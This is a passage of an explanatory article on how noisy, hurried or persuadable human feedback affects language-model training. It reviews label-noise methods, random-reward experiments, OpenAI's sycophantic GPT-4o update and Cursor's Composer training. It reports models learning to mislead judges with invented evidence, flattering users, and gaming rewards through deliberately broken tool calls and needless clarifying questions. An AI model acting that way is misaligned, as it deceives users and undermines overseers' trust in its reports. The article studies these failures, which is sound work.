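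and the corrected one is

$$-\log \frac{\exp(\Delta) + a}{\exp(\Delta) + 1}$$

where $a$ is the number of reversed labels per correct one. With a flip rate of 20%, $a$ is 0.25.

The ordinary loss keeps growing as the model and the label move further apart, while the corrected loss levels off, at about 1.39 for a flip rate of 20%. When the two answers have equal rewards, the gradient on the reward gap has size 0.5 under the ordinary loss and 0.3 under the corrected one. When the reward for the rater's choice is four points lower than the other answer's, the gradient has size 0.98 under the ordinary loss and 0.05 under the corrected one.

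The method treats a label that strongly contradicts the others as a mistake. This is usually right when errors are random, but not when the label comes from the one rater who noticed a rare danger.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on two small models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-3-1.7B, with the same sorts of task that Gao and colleagues had used. They reversed 0%, 20% or 40% of the labels and had GPT-5 compare each trained model with its starting point. These are the win rates:

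| Model and task | Training | No added flips | 20% added | 40% added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, conversation | Ordinary DPO | 85.4% | 80.4% | 69.8% |
| Llama, conversation | Corrected | 90.8% | 90.4% | 85.6% |
| Llama, summaries | Ordinary DPO | 72.2% | 64.6% | 56.1% |
| Llama, summaries | Corrected | 86.3% | 85.3% | 77.2% |
| Qwen, conversation | Ordinary DPO | 75.4% | 68.2% | 58.2% |
| Qwen, conversation | Corrected | 83.4% | 81.2% | 73.0% |
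| Qwen, summaries | Ordinary DPO | 73.9% | 65.4% | 54.5% |
| Qwen, summaries | Corrected | 84.6% | 83.0% | 71.3% |

Reversing 40% of the labels lowered ordinary DPO's scores by 16 to 19 points and the corrected version's by 5 to 13. The true error rates are higher than those in the column headings, because the original labels already contained mistakes. If 20% of the original labels were wrong, reversing 40% at random would leave 44% wrong.

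Some of the improvement probably doesn't come from modelling reversed labels. IPO, a variant of DPO that has no term for them, scored 86.5% on Llama's summaries without added flips, about the same as the corrected method. Ordinary DPO seems to have fitted these labels too closely, and methods that fit them less closely do better. The corrected method also isn't always the best, since a competing method, Dr.DPO, beat it on the same task with 40% added flips, scoring 82.9%.

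The correction requires that the flip rate is below one half, that the guessed rate is at least as high as the true one, and that careful raters never disagree. A developer who doesn't know the rate has to try several values and compare the resulting models using a judge the developer trusts.

Wang and colleagues point out that the flip rate may vary from pair to pair, as long as the guessed rate is at least as high as the highest actual one. A shared habit, such as picking the longer answer, can break this condition by pushing the flip rate above one half on some pairs. On those pairs, the corrected loss would treat the careful raters' labels as the mistakes.

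Nishimori and colleagues avoid having to guess the rate. They use a symmetric loss, for which the loss on a label and the loss on its reverse always add up to the same constant. One example is the probability that the model gives to the answer the rater rejected. Call this loss $\ell(\Delta)$, so that $\ell(\Delta) + \ell(-\Delta) = 1$. If a share $f$ of the labels is reversed, the average loss is

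$$(1-f)\,\ell(\Delta) + f\,\ell(-\Delta) = (1-2f)\,\ell(\Delta) + f$$

Random errors shrink the loss and add a constant, but the model that minimises it stays the same for any $f$ below one half.

However, this loss accounts only for which answer won and ignores the strength of people's preferences, which matters for traits such as sycophancy. If raters split 60–40, training pushes the rewards apart as far as it can, just as it would if they all agreed. The guarantee also assumes that a rater's chance of error depends only on which answer is better, so it doesn't cover a preference for length either.

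### Judges who can be persuaded

Random flips don't depend on what an answer says, so these experiments can't show whether training teaches a model to persuade people. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested for this effect with human judges. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people hired online had three minutes to decide which answer was right, and could consult the passage. In the other task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests.

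The time limits applied only to these judges, who evaluated the models before and after training. The rewards during training came from other sources. For the questions, one reward model was trained on human judgments of such arguments made without a time limit, and another on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two chatbots' answers. For programs, the reward depended on whether the code passed the problem's two easiest tests. This was meant to imitate the students, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

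| Source of reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untimed judgements | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The correctness of the models' outputs barely changed. The judges worked as hard as before. They used the full three minutes on the questions in both rounds, spent slightly longer on the programs after training, and were paid more for correct judgments. The models had learned to support wrong answers with convincing invented evidence and to write tangled programs that passed the judges' own tests. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness directly, it improved, and wrong outputs misled people much less often.

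Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the training code and found serious problems, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts). The reward models for the question-answering task were not given the passage. The model being trained was given only the beginning, which in about 86–88% of cases lacked the information needed to answer, by GPT-4o's assessment. When the researchers re-ran the original set-up, the model ended up choosing the same option about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

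They then repeated the Chatbot Arena version with a newer model, room to reason before answering, and the full passage for both the model and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. With the other changes but without the full passage, accuracy stayed close to chance. They didn't repeat the tests with human judges or retrain the other two versions, although they found that the code had also cut off roughly a third of the programming problems.

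The original team told Chandna and colleagues that limited information is part of realistic human evaluation. If so, the experiment is weak evidence about ordinary RLHF but a fairly good imitation of performative feedback. A reward model without the passage is like a rater who skips the source and judges by how the argument sounds. The experiment still can't show how much of the damage such a rater would do, because the model in training was also missing most of the passage. It does provide solid evidence that people trying to judge well can accept more wrong answers once a model has learned to argue for those answers.

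### Feedback before and after the outcome

A customer who asks a shop's chatbot which television to buy may read the advice carefully and still not know whether it was good until the television arrives. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared feedback given before and after that point.

In the simulated shop, a chatbot knows the prices and features of three products, and the customer has one absolute requirement, such as 8K resolution. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product that fails the requirement scores −1. If the product meets the requirement, the score is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. A customer who pays $1,860 when the cheapest suitable television costs $1,438 scores 0.77.

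Liang and colleagues trained chatbots on 10,000 comparisons made by a larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, playing a customer. For each comparison, the customer visited two shops and said which had served it better. In one version, it gave its verdict straight after the conversations. In the other, it first learned whether the product it had bought met the requirement.

A chatbot based on Llama-2-7B and trained on immediate feedback received an average satisfaction rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its customers' purchases scored −0.71. At least 71% of these customers must have bought something unsuitable. When the chatbot was trained on feedback given after the outcome, its rating was 0.41 and the purchases scored 0.18.

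Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with one of two chatbots based on Llama-3-8B.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the conversation (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average purchase score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first row matters most for anyone who collects ratings. Customers could hardly tell the two chatbots apart at the end of the conversation, and collecting more ratings then would only have confirmed the tie. They had no reason to be careless and gave their honest opinions, but they did not yet have the information they needed.

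The simulated customer seems to have been a reasonable stand-in, since it agreed with the majority of 30 people in each of ten scenarios, though ten is a small number. The outcomes were unusually easy to simulate because the software only had to look up whether a television had the right resolution. Predicting what a change to a large codebase will break in six months is much harder. But the prediction may not need to be perfect, since purchases still scored 0.12 when the small chatbot's own model simulated the outcomes.

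Feedback after the outcome left one loophole, because customers learned only about the product they had bought. One chatbot recommended a $950 dishwasher as the only one with adjustable racks and did not mention a $770 model that also had them. The customer got a suitable dishwasher and never found out about the cheaper one. Similarly, a reviewer who sees that an agent's code works may not know that a simpler solution was available.

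Some developers already collect a rough form of this feedback. Cursor, for example, checks whether an edit stays in the codebase, which gives problems some time to appear.

### A few labels in the right places

Most comparisons are easy enough for an AI to label correctly, so human labels for them add little. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) tried to use human labels only where they would make a difference.

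The researchers had GPT-4o label all the comparisons and trained a reward model on its labels. They then looked for labels that conflicted with the reward model's predictions. These were more likely to be mistakes because they didn't fit the pattern in GPT-4o's other choices. The researchers reversed the labels with the strongest conflict and had humans label the next most suspicious comparisons. They trained a new reward model on the human-labeled comparisons, each counted four times, and the AI labels that seemed most likely to be correct. They repeated this process for several rounds.

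This took human labels for 6% of the conversation data, or about 9,700 comparisons, and 7% of the summaries, or about 6,500. The final reward model then labelled the whole dataset, and Xu and colleagues used the result to train a small language model with DPO. Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared it with its starting point, and these are the win rates:

| Labels used | Conversation | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
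| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o and randomly placed human labels | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o and the same number of targeted human labels | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human labels for everything | 55.7% | 60.2% |

The human labels steered the reward model. In a variant that began with labels from the weaker GPT-4o mini, the reward model's accuracy on conversations was 75.7% after five rounds without human labels. With human labels for about 5% of the data, it reached 87.7%.

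The comparison with full human labelling is weaker than it looks, because Xu and colleagues used labels from existing datasets instead of collecting new ones, and changed many of them first. They trained a reward model on the original labels and reversed those that didn't match its predictions, which were 25% of the conversation labels and 20% of the summary labels. The reversals made the labels more regular and easier for a reward model to learn, which probably favours a method built around reward models.

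Training on all 161,000 original labels for the conversation task gave a win rate of just 51.0%, and reversing a quarter of them raised it to 55.7%. An organisation can evidently collect many human labels and get little from them, so the number of ratings a vendor delivers is a poor measure of how much influence people have on the model.

When a method relies on fewer human labels, careless ones do more harm. This method sends people the difficult comparisons, where a rater in a hurry is most tempted to guess, and counts each guess four times. It may also miss errors that GPT-4o makes consistently. If GPT-4o always chose longer answers, the reward model would learn to score them higher. Its scores would then match the faulty labels, and nobody would ask a person to check them. Xu and colleagues have people check a sample of the safest-looking labels, less than 0.1% of the data, which would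 reveal a gross mismatch but could easily miss a modest bias.

### From short answers to agents' work

None of these teams compared a model trained on people's careful labels with one trained on the same people's hurried labels. They reversed labels by formula or had a language model play the customer, and where people took part directly, they mostly judged the finished models. The missing experiment needn't be very expensive, since 10,000 labels would cost $12,500 at $15 an hour and five minutes per comparison. It would show how carelessness actually biases labels, which a formula for reversing them has to assume.

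The models that gave the answers were also small, with 8 billion parameters or fewer wherever the papers give a size. Larger models might be better at ignoring random errors, but they might also be better at finding out what persuades a judge. We can't tell from these experiments which effect would be greater.

The tasks mostly involved writing replies, summaries and product advice, which a person can read in a minute or two. Wen and colleagues' programming tasks are the closest to an agent's work, but a coding agent may take 40 steps before anyone reviews the result. If the trainer turns that review into one reward for the whole task, an approval rewards all 40 steps, including any the reviewer never looked at.

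## Training experiments with random rewards

A model's test scores can rise a great deal even when a coin flip decides every reward in training. So if a company trains a model on people's ratings and its scores rise, the rise alone doesn't show that the ratings worked, though the company will probably conclude that they did.

### A 21-point gain from coin flips

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Alibaba's small mathematics model, several times, changing only the rewards. They tested each version on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems, on which the original model scored 49.4%.

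| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 points |
| The answer the untrained model gave most often | 27.1 points |
| A wrong answer that the untrained model often gave | 24.1 points |
| Heads on a coin flip | 21.4 points |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 points |

The Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse with coin-flip rewards, although correct rewards still helped the OLMo models. Even for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, most of the effect disappeared on AIME 2025, a competition whose questions are newer than the model's training data. Rewards that did not use the correct answers changed its accuracy on those questions by −0.4 to 4.5 points.

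Much of the MATH-500 gain came from the model writing Python code more often. Before the extra training, it did so in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code and had to predict the output itself. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, and answers without it 28.0%. Training on coin-flip rewards raised the share with code to over 90%. If nothing else had changed, going from 65% to 95% would have added about 10 points, roughly half the gain.

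Shao and colleagues also brought out the habit without training. When they made the model begin every answer with a statement that it would use Python, its accuracy rose by 15.0 points. The same opening lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by 21.6 points.

So the random rewards seem to have strengthened something the model already did, which happened to help on this test. Why they would strengthen anything is less clear. The training algorithm, GRPO, has the model write 16 answers to each problem, then makes those with above-average rewards more likely and the rest less likely. If most of the model's answers are correct, most of the rewarded ones will be correct, but so will most of the penalised ones, and the two effects should cancel.

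### Clipping

Shao and colleagues explain this by clipping, which limits how far GRPO can move the model when it updates several times on the same batch of answers. Clipping applies to each token, a word or piece of a word that the model writes. Once a token's probability has risen by more than 20%, a reward can't raise it further, and once it has fallen by more than 20%, a penalty can't lower it further. In both cases, the probability can still move back the other way.

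With coin-flip rewards, the upward and downward pushes cancel as long as the token's probability stays between these limits. Outside them, only the push back towards its starting value remains. A token that starts at 2% reaches its upper limit at 2.4%, so clipping soon holds it down. A token that starts at 85% would have an upper limit of 102%, which it can never reach, so clipping can only stop it from falling. Over many updates, the model does more of what it already usually did.

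When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, coin-flip rewards no longer gave a reliable gain over 650 training steps. Some runs without clipping reached high accuracy, but they were erratic. In the 2026 revision of the paper, Shao and colleagues still attribute the gains to clipping.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, repeated the experiment and got nearly the opposite result. Accuracy often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it. Clipping also affected no more than 0.2% of tokens at any point, and Chen and colleagues calculate that the ordinary updates were at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This calculation is weaker evidence than the unclipped runs, because the ordinary updates have no consistent direction under random rewards, so a much smaller update that always favours likely tokens could still matter after hundreds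 of steps.

### Test questions the model had seen

Another explanation is that the model had memorised much of the test. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B only the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. It completed 54.6% of the problems word for word and answered 53.6% correctly. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer test, Qwen completed none of the problems.

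Wu and colleagues then trained the model on arithmetic problems that a program had just generated, so it could not have seen them before. Only correct rewards gave steady gains. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains at best, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined the model's performance.

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for signs of memorisation inside the model. As training on incorrect rewards went on, the model assigned higher probability to the answers to MATH-500 problems but got worse at predicting the text of the problems, as one might expect if it had learned to recall the answers. They traced the recall to a few middle layers, where strengthening or weakening particular neurons could raise or lower accuracy on the problems the model seemed to have memorised.

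Memory can't explain all of the improvement, though. Yan and colleagues still found a small gain on LiveMathBench, and the model improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. They suggest that it had learned to lay out its solutions in a standard way.

Chen and colleagues tested the explanation on two other models. A Llama model trained on a stronger model's solutions improved with random rewards, while a smaller Qwen-Math model whose training data may have included the test did not improve as much. But the Llama model is a poor test case, because both its base model and the stronger model showed signs of having been trained on MATH-500.

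Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence in *Probe with Participation Trophies* that memory is not the whole explanation. They trained saved versions, or checkpoints, of the open model OLMo-2-7B on newly generated arithmetic problems. One checkpoint started at 13.5% accuracy and gained an average of 26.8 percentage points from random rewards. Four of its eight runs ended between 59.0% and 77.5%.

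### The starting model

Chen and colleagues think the strength of the starting model matters most. If a model already gets most answers right, there are few wrong answers for a coin flip to reward. Suppose $n$ of the 16 answers to a problem are correct. Compared with correct rewards, coin flips cost the correct answers an average of

$$\frac{n\,(16-n)}{16}$$

units of reward, measured from the group's average. The loss is 4 when half the answers are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. The variation from one batch to the next shrinks as well, which fits the smoother training that Chen and colleagues saw in strong models.

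However, the formula is symmetrical. A model with only two correct answers also loses 1.75, so the average loss alone can't explain why weak models do badly. Losing less also doesn't explain why a model would gain anything.

Mao and colleagues tested whether the quality of the answers is what matters. They took one OLMo-2 checkpoint from the end of pretraining and another from slightly later, after the developers had switched to a more selective mix of data. Each checkpoint wrote a set of answers, and a coin flip assigned the rewards. The researchers then trained both checkpoints on both sets, 16 times each. Within a set, both checkpoints learned from the same answers and rewards.

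| Checkpoint that wrote the answers | Checkpoint in training | Starting accuracy | Average gain | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 points | 9.5% |
| Earlier | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 points | 80.0% |
| Later | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 points | 14.0% |
| Later | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 points | 57.0% |

The later checkpoint gained more from both sets of answers, so answer quality can't be the only factor. The evidence is much stronger for the later checkpoint's answers. On the earlier checkpoint's answers, the single run that reached 80.0% accounts for about 4.2 of the 4.5 points.

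In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens, so there was nothing to solve. A checkpoint that started at 20.5% accuracy reached 68.5% in the best of 32 runs when the prompt kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning. Without the instruction, accuracy never rose above 23%. The instruction alone seems to have brought out behaviour that random rewards could sometimes strengthen.

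The choice of prompts also affects whether random rewards help or harm. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, conclude that random rewards can help when all the prompts are maths problems the model usually gets right, but that on a broad mix of prompts they make the model's output more random and its performance worse. Most human feedback covers a broad mix, so a company with careless raters shouldn't expect a gain like Qwen's.

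These explanations are compatible, because clipping could strengthen a model's habits and recalling a memorised answer could be one of them. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of faulty automatic rewards, leaves the question open because the experiments used different prompts, clipping settings and models.

### What decides the effect of a faulty reward

Gupta and Joshi conclude that three things decide how training responds to a faulty reward, one of which is the kind of error. Random errors mostly slow learning down. When Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, a Qwen model reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without errors. Errors that a model can learn to trigger do much more harm. Egashira and colleagues used a checker that wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python", and accuracy on their arithmetic tasks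 ended at 0.6% instead of 85.6%. When a similar loophole worked only half the time, the model did not exploit it.

The effect also depends on what the model already tends to do, because it can learn to exploit a loophole only if it happens to find it. The length of training, the penalty for drifting from the original model, and how often good work is rewarded also matter. A delay in learning becomes a permanent loss if training stops on schedule, and the model learns to cheat most easily when good work is rarely rewarded.

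Gupta and Joshi's review covers automatic checkers and mostly leaves out reward models trained on people's preferences, so applying its conclusions to human raters is an inference. The distinction between random and systematic error probably carries over. Raters who click out of boredom produce something like random error, while raters who share a taste for long or confident answers produce a consistent bias that the model can exploit. The model's existing habits and the length of training should also matter, whether the reward comes from a checker or a person.

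The gains from coin-flip rewards are less likely to carry over to random preference labels. In the coin-flip experiments, a new flip decided the reward for every answer, so the same answer could earn a reward one time and a penalty the next. A reward model trained on random labels would give the same answer the same score every time, so a policy could learn to produce high-scoring answers even though the scores were arbitrary. Random labels might therefore do harm where random rewards would do nothing. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, which used DPO, fully random labels did make the model worse.

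The use of human feedback closest to these experiments is a system that uses reviewers' approvals directly as rewards, but the evidence is thin even for such systems. Gupta and Joshi found no studies that trained agents on long tasks using faulty checkers, and 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used a Qwen model.

### A control for human feedback

A company can find out how much its feedback contributed by training a second copy of the model on shuffled feedback. Everything else stays the same, including the prompts, algorithm and number of training steps. For approvals, the company keeps the overall approval rate and assigns the approvals to outputs at random. For preference labels, it flips a coin to decide which answer is labeled better. It then credits the feedback only with the difference between the two copies. Shao and colleagues, as well as Gupta and Joshi, recommend a similar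 comparison with random rewards for research on training methods.

On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 29.1 points with correct rewards and 21.4 with random ones, so only 7.7 points, or about 26% of the gain, depended on the rewards being correct. A company that compared only the scores before and after training would have overestimated this contribution almost fourfold.

That 26% is specific to this model and this test, because it depends on the model's useful Python habit, a test it had largely memorised, and a low starting score. A follow-up, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, found an odd prompt that raised the model's score by 19.4 points without training. If the trained models' scores stayed the same, correct rewards would have added 9.7 points to that higher start and random rewards 2.0. The difference would still be 7.7 points, but it would make up 79% of the gain from correct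 rewards. A company should therefore report the difference in points rather than the share.

In Mao and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, an OLMo-2 checkpoint from the end of pretraining gained an average of 79.5 points from correct rewards and 4.3 from random ones, so about 95% of the gain depended on the rewards being correct.

One shuffled copy isn't enough because runs with random rewards vary so much. Four of Mao and colleagues' runs improved sharply and four did not, so a company that trained a single control could get either result. Training several copies of each kind would give a fairer comparison. This is practical for small models, since each of Shao and colleagues' runs took about a day on eight graphics processors, but a company with a very large model would probably have to run the test on a smaller one.

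The company should also compare both copies with the starting model. If shuffled feedback makes the model worse, part of the difference between the copies comes from that damage rather than from people's feedback improving on the starting model.

A clear difference shows that the feedback contained useful information, but not that the information came from people. If raters had pasted every comparison into a good chatbot, their labels would still work better than shuffled ones. To detect this, the company could train another copy on the chatbot's labels. Shao and colleagues' experiment offers a rough parallel. Rewarding the untrained model's own most common answer produced a gain of 27.1 points, 5.7 more than rewarding by coin flip and only 2.0 less than rewarding correct answers.

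## What user feedback did to models in deployment

OpenAI, Cursor and Anthropic have each published accounts of how people respond to a product in daily use. None of these accounts reports a control model trained on shuffled feedback, so they are weaker evidence about causes than the small training experiments. But they cover real users giving feedback in passing, and in OpenAI's case users' clicks helped change a chatbot that 500 million people used each week.

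### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updated GPT-4o, which was the default model in ChatGPT. Developers tested many small training changes separately, then combined them in a single model. During reinforcement learning, several reward signals scored each answer, for example on whether it was correct, whether it was safe and whether users would like it. The relative weights of these signals shaped the model's behaviour.

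OpenAI's April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

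Changes that pass their tests one at a time could together make a model more flattering, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the combined reward scores a flattering answer 0.5 points below a frank one, and each of three changes raises the flattering answer's score by 0.2 points. With any one change, the flattering answer is still 0.3 points behind, but with all three it is 0.1 points ahead, and training makes flattery more common. Tests of the single changes would have shown the gap narrowing only if they had measured flattery, and OpenAI had no test for sycophancy among its launch evaluations.

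Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, infers that OpenAI trained a reward model to predict users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Such a model would be unusual, because a click rates one answer rather than comparing two. He thinks the model was probably too easy to exploit, since reinforcement learning with several rewards tends to improve whichever reward is simplest. He also wonders who regularly presses thumbs-up, since the reasons for it are less obvious than the frustration that leads people to press thumbs-down.

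Another likely problem is that the same person writes the prompt and rates the answer. Lambert quotes John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, who thinks this probably produces sycophancy. Someone who wrote a business plan may enjoy hearing that it is brilliant, while a paid rater has no stake in the praise. Most of the clicks were probably still sincere, because people who press thumbs-up after a compliment have formed an opinion of the answer, even if they may not have considered whether the compliment was deserved.

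OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that OpenAI's teams similarly concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. These accounts agree, but they all come from people inside the company. None gives the weight of the click signal or compares the update with a version trained without it. The clicks are a plausible main cause of the flattery, but nobody outside OpenAI can say how much they contributed compared with the other changes.

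### The testers OpenAI overruled

Before launching the update, OpenAI ran automated evaluations, gave the model to a small number of users in an A/B test, and had experienced staff talk to it. The evaluations generally looked good and the users seemed to like the model, but some of the staff said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI considered holding the update back because of these concerns alone, but launched it because of the positive signals from users. It later described this as the wrong decision.

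The A/B test was a poor check for flattery because it measured, among other things, how often users pressed thumbs-up, and training had just rewarded the model for answers that earn a thumbs-up. A model that had learned to earn thumbs-up by flattering users would do well in both training and the test. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users in the test also preferred this version's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

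The accounts differ on how clear the warning was. According to OpenAI, the testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more worried about the change in tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal test results. The difference matters because managers can dismiss vague unease more easily than a complaint that the model praises everything.

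OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. The most vocal users complained right away. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Late on Sunday, to reduce the damage quickly, OpenAI changed the system prompt (the instructions the model receives with every conversation). On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

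Users' clicks, which took a second each, helped to change the model's weights. Experts who had spent significant time with the model raised objections, and OpenAI debated them, but they changed neither the weights nor the launch. This was partly because of OpenAI's rules. Its safety evaluations, which mostly covered harm by malicious users, could block a launch, but it had no comparable rule for personality problems, so it could run hands-on tests without being bound by the results.

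The software developer Simon Willison (2025) thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake in the episode was letting its automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the people who had talked to the model. Lambert is more sympathetic. He points out that models often feel a little strange before release, and that it is hard to trust a gut feeling when perhaps hundreds of measurements point the other way. Overruling the testers once also doesn't show that OpenAI always ignored them, since their comments may have changed earlier updates.

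The rollback did not remove the problem completely. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the late-March version OpenAI restored was also sycophantic, but the company did not want to lose that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that the "last couple of" updates made the chatbot too sycophantic.

### Whether OpenAI kept its promises

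After the rollback, OpenAI promised to

- approve the model's behaviour explicitly before each launch, and block a launch over problems such as deception or personality even if the A/B tests look good
- include tests for sycophancy in the launch process
- let interested users try some updates before release and comment on them
- give hands-on testing more weight in the final decision
- improve its automated evaluations and A/B tests, including those that check whether models follow its published rules for their behaviour
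- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

It had also promised to give long-term satisfaction heavy weight and to let users choose between personalities.

Four former US government technologists pointed out in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* of 30 July 2025 that OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone independent to verify them.

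OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that developers scored the new model's answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training. On a fixed set of test conversations, the sycophancy score was 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o and 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

This is good evidence that OpenAI began to measure sycophancy and train against it. The size of the improvement is less certain, because it is unclear from the card's section on sycophancy whether the same grader supplied both the reward and the test scores. If it did, the model may partly have learned to flatter in ways the grader does not detect.

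OpenAI has also tested and documented smaller updates. For an October 2025 update to ChatGPT's default model, it created new evaluations, including of emotional reliance on the chatbot. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) includes mental-health tests with simulated users, and OpenAI published safety evaluations, including of mental health, with an update in August 2026. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* web page lists several more additions to system cards for updates in October 2026. By late 2025, users could also choose the chatbot's personality, with options including "candid" and "quirky".

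The promise to listen to testers is harder to check from outside, because a system card lists a released model's scores but doesn't show whether a tester's unease would now be enough to stop a launch.

Users' behaviour also continued to shape ChatGPT. GPT-5 launched with a router, a component that decides which model answers each question. OpenAI trains it continuously on signals such as when users switch models and which responses they prefer. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told staff in October 2025 that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. That goal gives OpenAI a reason to favour whatever brings people back, though the company could meet it without flattery.

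### Training Composer on what programmers keep

Developers usually train coding agents in simulated programming environments. Jackson and colleagues explain that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it, which is why Cursor also trains its agent, Composer, on the behaviour of real users.

Each five-hour cycle uses billions of tokens of interactions with the current version. Before releasing the retrained model, Cursor runs coding tests to catch serious regressions. Speed matters because training works best with feedback on the version being trained, and feedback on an older version may concern habits the model no longer has.

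In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, users kept the agent's edits 2.28% more often and sent dissatisfied follow-up messages 3.13% less often, and the agent responded 10.3% faster. Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error, and they don't say whether the first two figures are relative changes or percentage points. The test compares whole versions of the product, so it can't separate the effect of training on users' responses from the gain that any further training would have brought. Cursor also bases its training rewards on these kinds of user behaviour, so gains on the first two measures are weaker evidence than gains on something the training did not target.

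Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad rewards in training. One involved tool calls, the commands an agent uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, which kept those failures from counting against it.

Suppose success earns 1 point and failure loses 1 point. On a task with a 20% chance of success, an honest attempt averages −0.6 points, while a broken call scores 0. Breaking the call scores better on every task with less than an even chance of success. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. In the example, a broken call would then score −1, which is worse than the average for an honest attempt.

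The other trick was harder to spot. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and it received no penalty for code it did not write, so it learned to ask a clarifying question whenever an edit looked risky. A good agent should ask when a request is ambiguous, but the reward did not penalise asking too often. The editing rate would have kept falling steeply if Cursor had not noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the rate.

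Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk with real users than in a simulation, but also more likely to be caught. A model that cheats in a simulated test gets a higher score, whereas people who need working code will complain, which turns each attempt into something like a bug report. They add that if the reward truly captures what users want, a model that earns more of it is better by definition.

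That last condition is the weak point. Both tricks exploited how Cursor converted behaviour into rewards, and the company's monitoring revealed the excess of questions. Users can object only to problems they notice, and approval fatigue probably leads some to keep code they have not read.

The rate of kept edits can't show whether an agent is making fewer bad edits or users are catching fewer of them. Suppose, as an invented example, that Composer makes 1,000 edits, of which 200 are bad. Users keep all the good edits and catch half of the bad ones, so 900 edits survive. After more training, 920 of 1,000 survive, a relative rise of about 2.2%. The agent may now make only 160 bad edits, with users still catching half. Or it may still make 200, but they look more convincing and users catch only 80. Users would probably send fewer dissatisfied messages in both cases.

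Cursor has some protection against the worse possibility. Its coding tests don't depend on whether users are paying attention, and code that crashes will annoy even a programmer who never read it. The main gap is faults that stay hidden for weeks, because Composer usually receives its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit.

### High ratings for conversations that take over people's judgement

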